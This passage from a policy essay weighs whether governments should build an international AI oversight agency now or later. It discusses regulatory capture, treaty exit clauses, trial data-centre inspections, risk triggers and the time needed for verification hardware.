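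Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and he favoured rules that adapt to new evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out for governments, which are to keep rules flexible or to try to predict a technology's effects earlier. Prediction has a poor record in AI, so flexibility looks more promising.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the expertise, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. Bullock (2026) contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which governments would restrict frontier models until developers had adequately proved them safe. An inspector who knows how data centres work would be useful under many different rules, whereas a compute threshold can become obsolete within a year or two.

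In practice, capacities and rules can overlap. A legal power to demand companies' records is both, and officials who hold it will probably want to use it. Still, a government can correct a mistaken training programme for inspectors much more easily than a mistaken treaty.

Treaties can also plan for their own revision. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. For an agreement limiting training runs, Finke recommends a fixed first period in which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely raise the limit.

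Finke would also let a member leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke reasons that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be able to leave at least that quickly if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. But the remaining members would then have only four months' warning of a new race.

### Capture and excessive power

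An agency built early would depend heavily on the leading companies, because few people outside them would know enough to write its rules. The United States has already had a small version of this problem. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government was developing a voluntary testing framework in talks with a handful of dominant firms. Smaller and open-source developers feared that government approval would entrench closed models. According to a person familiar with one briefing, officials had not clearly defined which models counted as "state-of-the-art" or as national security risks.

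Companies could also capture the regulator by funding it. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, notes that the industry would fund the testing body Demis Hassabis proposed in July. Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, rejects the suspicion that the signatories want to capture the regulator, and writes that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere (O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). He may well be right, but a sincere company can still write rules that suit its own methods. Public funding and published definitions would protect against this better than good intentions.

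Leading states could capture an agency too. The draft by Scher and colleagues would at first give the United States and China sole control of the governing council. This might be necessary to get both to join, but other countries would have to accept limits they had no vote on.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about the power governments would gain. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, they argue, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones. Governments might then control what researchers publish or where they work, and each new technology would bring demands for more control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course carries more risk.

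An agency could be designed to hold less power. The IAEA's inspectors report what they find but cannot close a reactor, and a similar limit would stop AI inspectors from shutting down a company they disliked. The agency's mandate could also cover only the largest data centres. These limits would make it weaker in an emergency, which is a real drawback because a fast-moving danger is the main reason for building it early.

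Governments that wait for proof of danger may still end up with an overbearing agency, because they are unlikely to design one carefully in a panic. The Institute for Progress expects political leaders under such pressure to adopt crude measures, such as a ban on data centres. Winter and Bullock write that if governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose extraordinary controls, warn that neglecting resilience now may force governments into harsher and less effective measures later.

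### Preparing without building

Governments could prepare the parts of an agency that take longest, as a middle course between building it now and waiting for proof of danger. A common finding in RAND's research on advanced AI, according to its *Planning and Preparedness*, is that governments must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. AI Prospects' *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that preparation is valuable even if policy does not change immediately, because it would let governments change course quickly.

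| Preparation | Who has proposed it | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty text | Scher and colleagues | Researchers have published drafts |
| Trained inspectors | Belfield, building on the national testing institutes | Joint tests of AI models, but not of data centres |
| Trial inspections | Belfield and the Institute for Progress | Small engineering pilots |
| Agreed triggers with scheduled reviews | Karnofsky for triggers, Finke for reviews | Company policies and some compute thresholds in law |
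| A watching brief | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | A UN scientific panel that may not prescribe policy |

A draft treaty saves time because negotiators can start by debating an existing text. Scher and colleagues wrote one to have ready when political leaders want it, and they explain how its articles relate to existing agreements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists questions that governments would have to settle before they could halt AI development together, including what to prohibit, which institution would oversee the halt, and which more reliable checks to use when an initial monitor raises an alarm.

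Inspectors need practice, and the national testing institutes' joint exercises provide some. In July 2025 their network published the results of its third exercise, which included tests of AI agents' hacking ability (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, Japan and Kenya, and says the network has published a best-practice guide. In the exercises, staff from different countries learn to test models in the same way, but not to count chips or search a data centre for a hidden training run.

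The Institute for Progress has the most detailed plan for trial inspections. Teams from companies or national institutes would each receive a small cluster of AI chips, run real work on it and sign mock agreements about its use. Teams would win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. The organisers would later build a pilot data centre whose operators could prove what its chips were doing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) likewise recommends that the US government set up a verification project, to keep the option of choosing an international agreement over a race.

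These trials would not need a treaty, so the United States could run them while still rejecting global governance. The Institute for Progress estimates that an ideal cluster for early experiments would cost perhaps tens of millions of dollars, and it wants at least $84 million a year for the US testing institute. It says that, by one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification. Even a modest programme could therefore greatly enlarge the field.

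Triggers would link the preparation to a decision to act. The Institute for Progress suggests that if AI-run research passed an agreed threshold, governments would encourage companies to move staff and computing power into safety work or useful applications. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments said they wanted to identify thresholds for severe risk and develop proposals before the next summit, in France. By December 2026 the summits had not produced binding common safeguards. Scheduled reviews would let governments correct a badly chosen threshold and might also reduce false alarms.

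Someone also has to watch for the danger. The UN's advisers called a "watching brief" by distinguished experts a reasonable first step (paragraph 208). The UN's scientific panel does part of this work and can warn governments that a risk has grown, but no body has the job of declaring that a trigger has been met.

Preparation would shorten some delays more than others. It can give an agency a draft treaty, a staff and tested methods, but it can't make parliaments ratify the treaty. The cut from four years to one in the example above assumes that a frightened government would consent quickly. Hardware would also take time. By the estimate Ansari cites, new verification features in AI chips would need roughly six to eight years to come into wide use, so governments that want them ready for an emergency in the early 2030s would have to start paying for them now.
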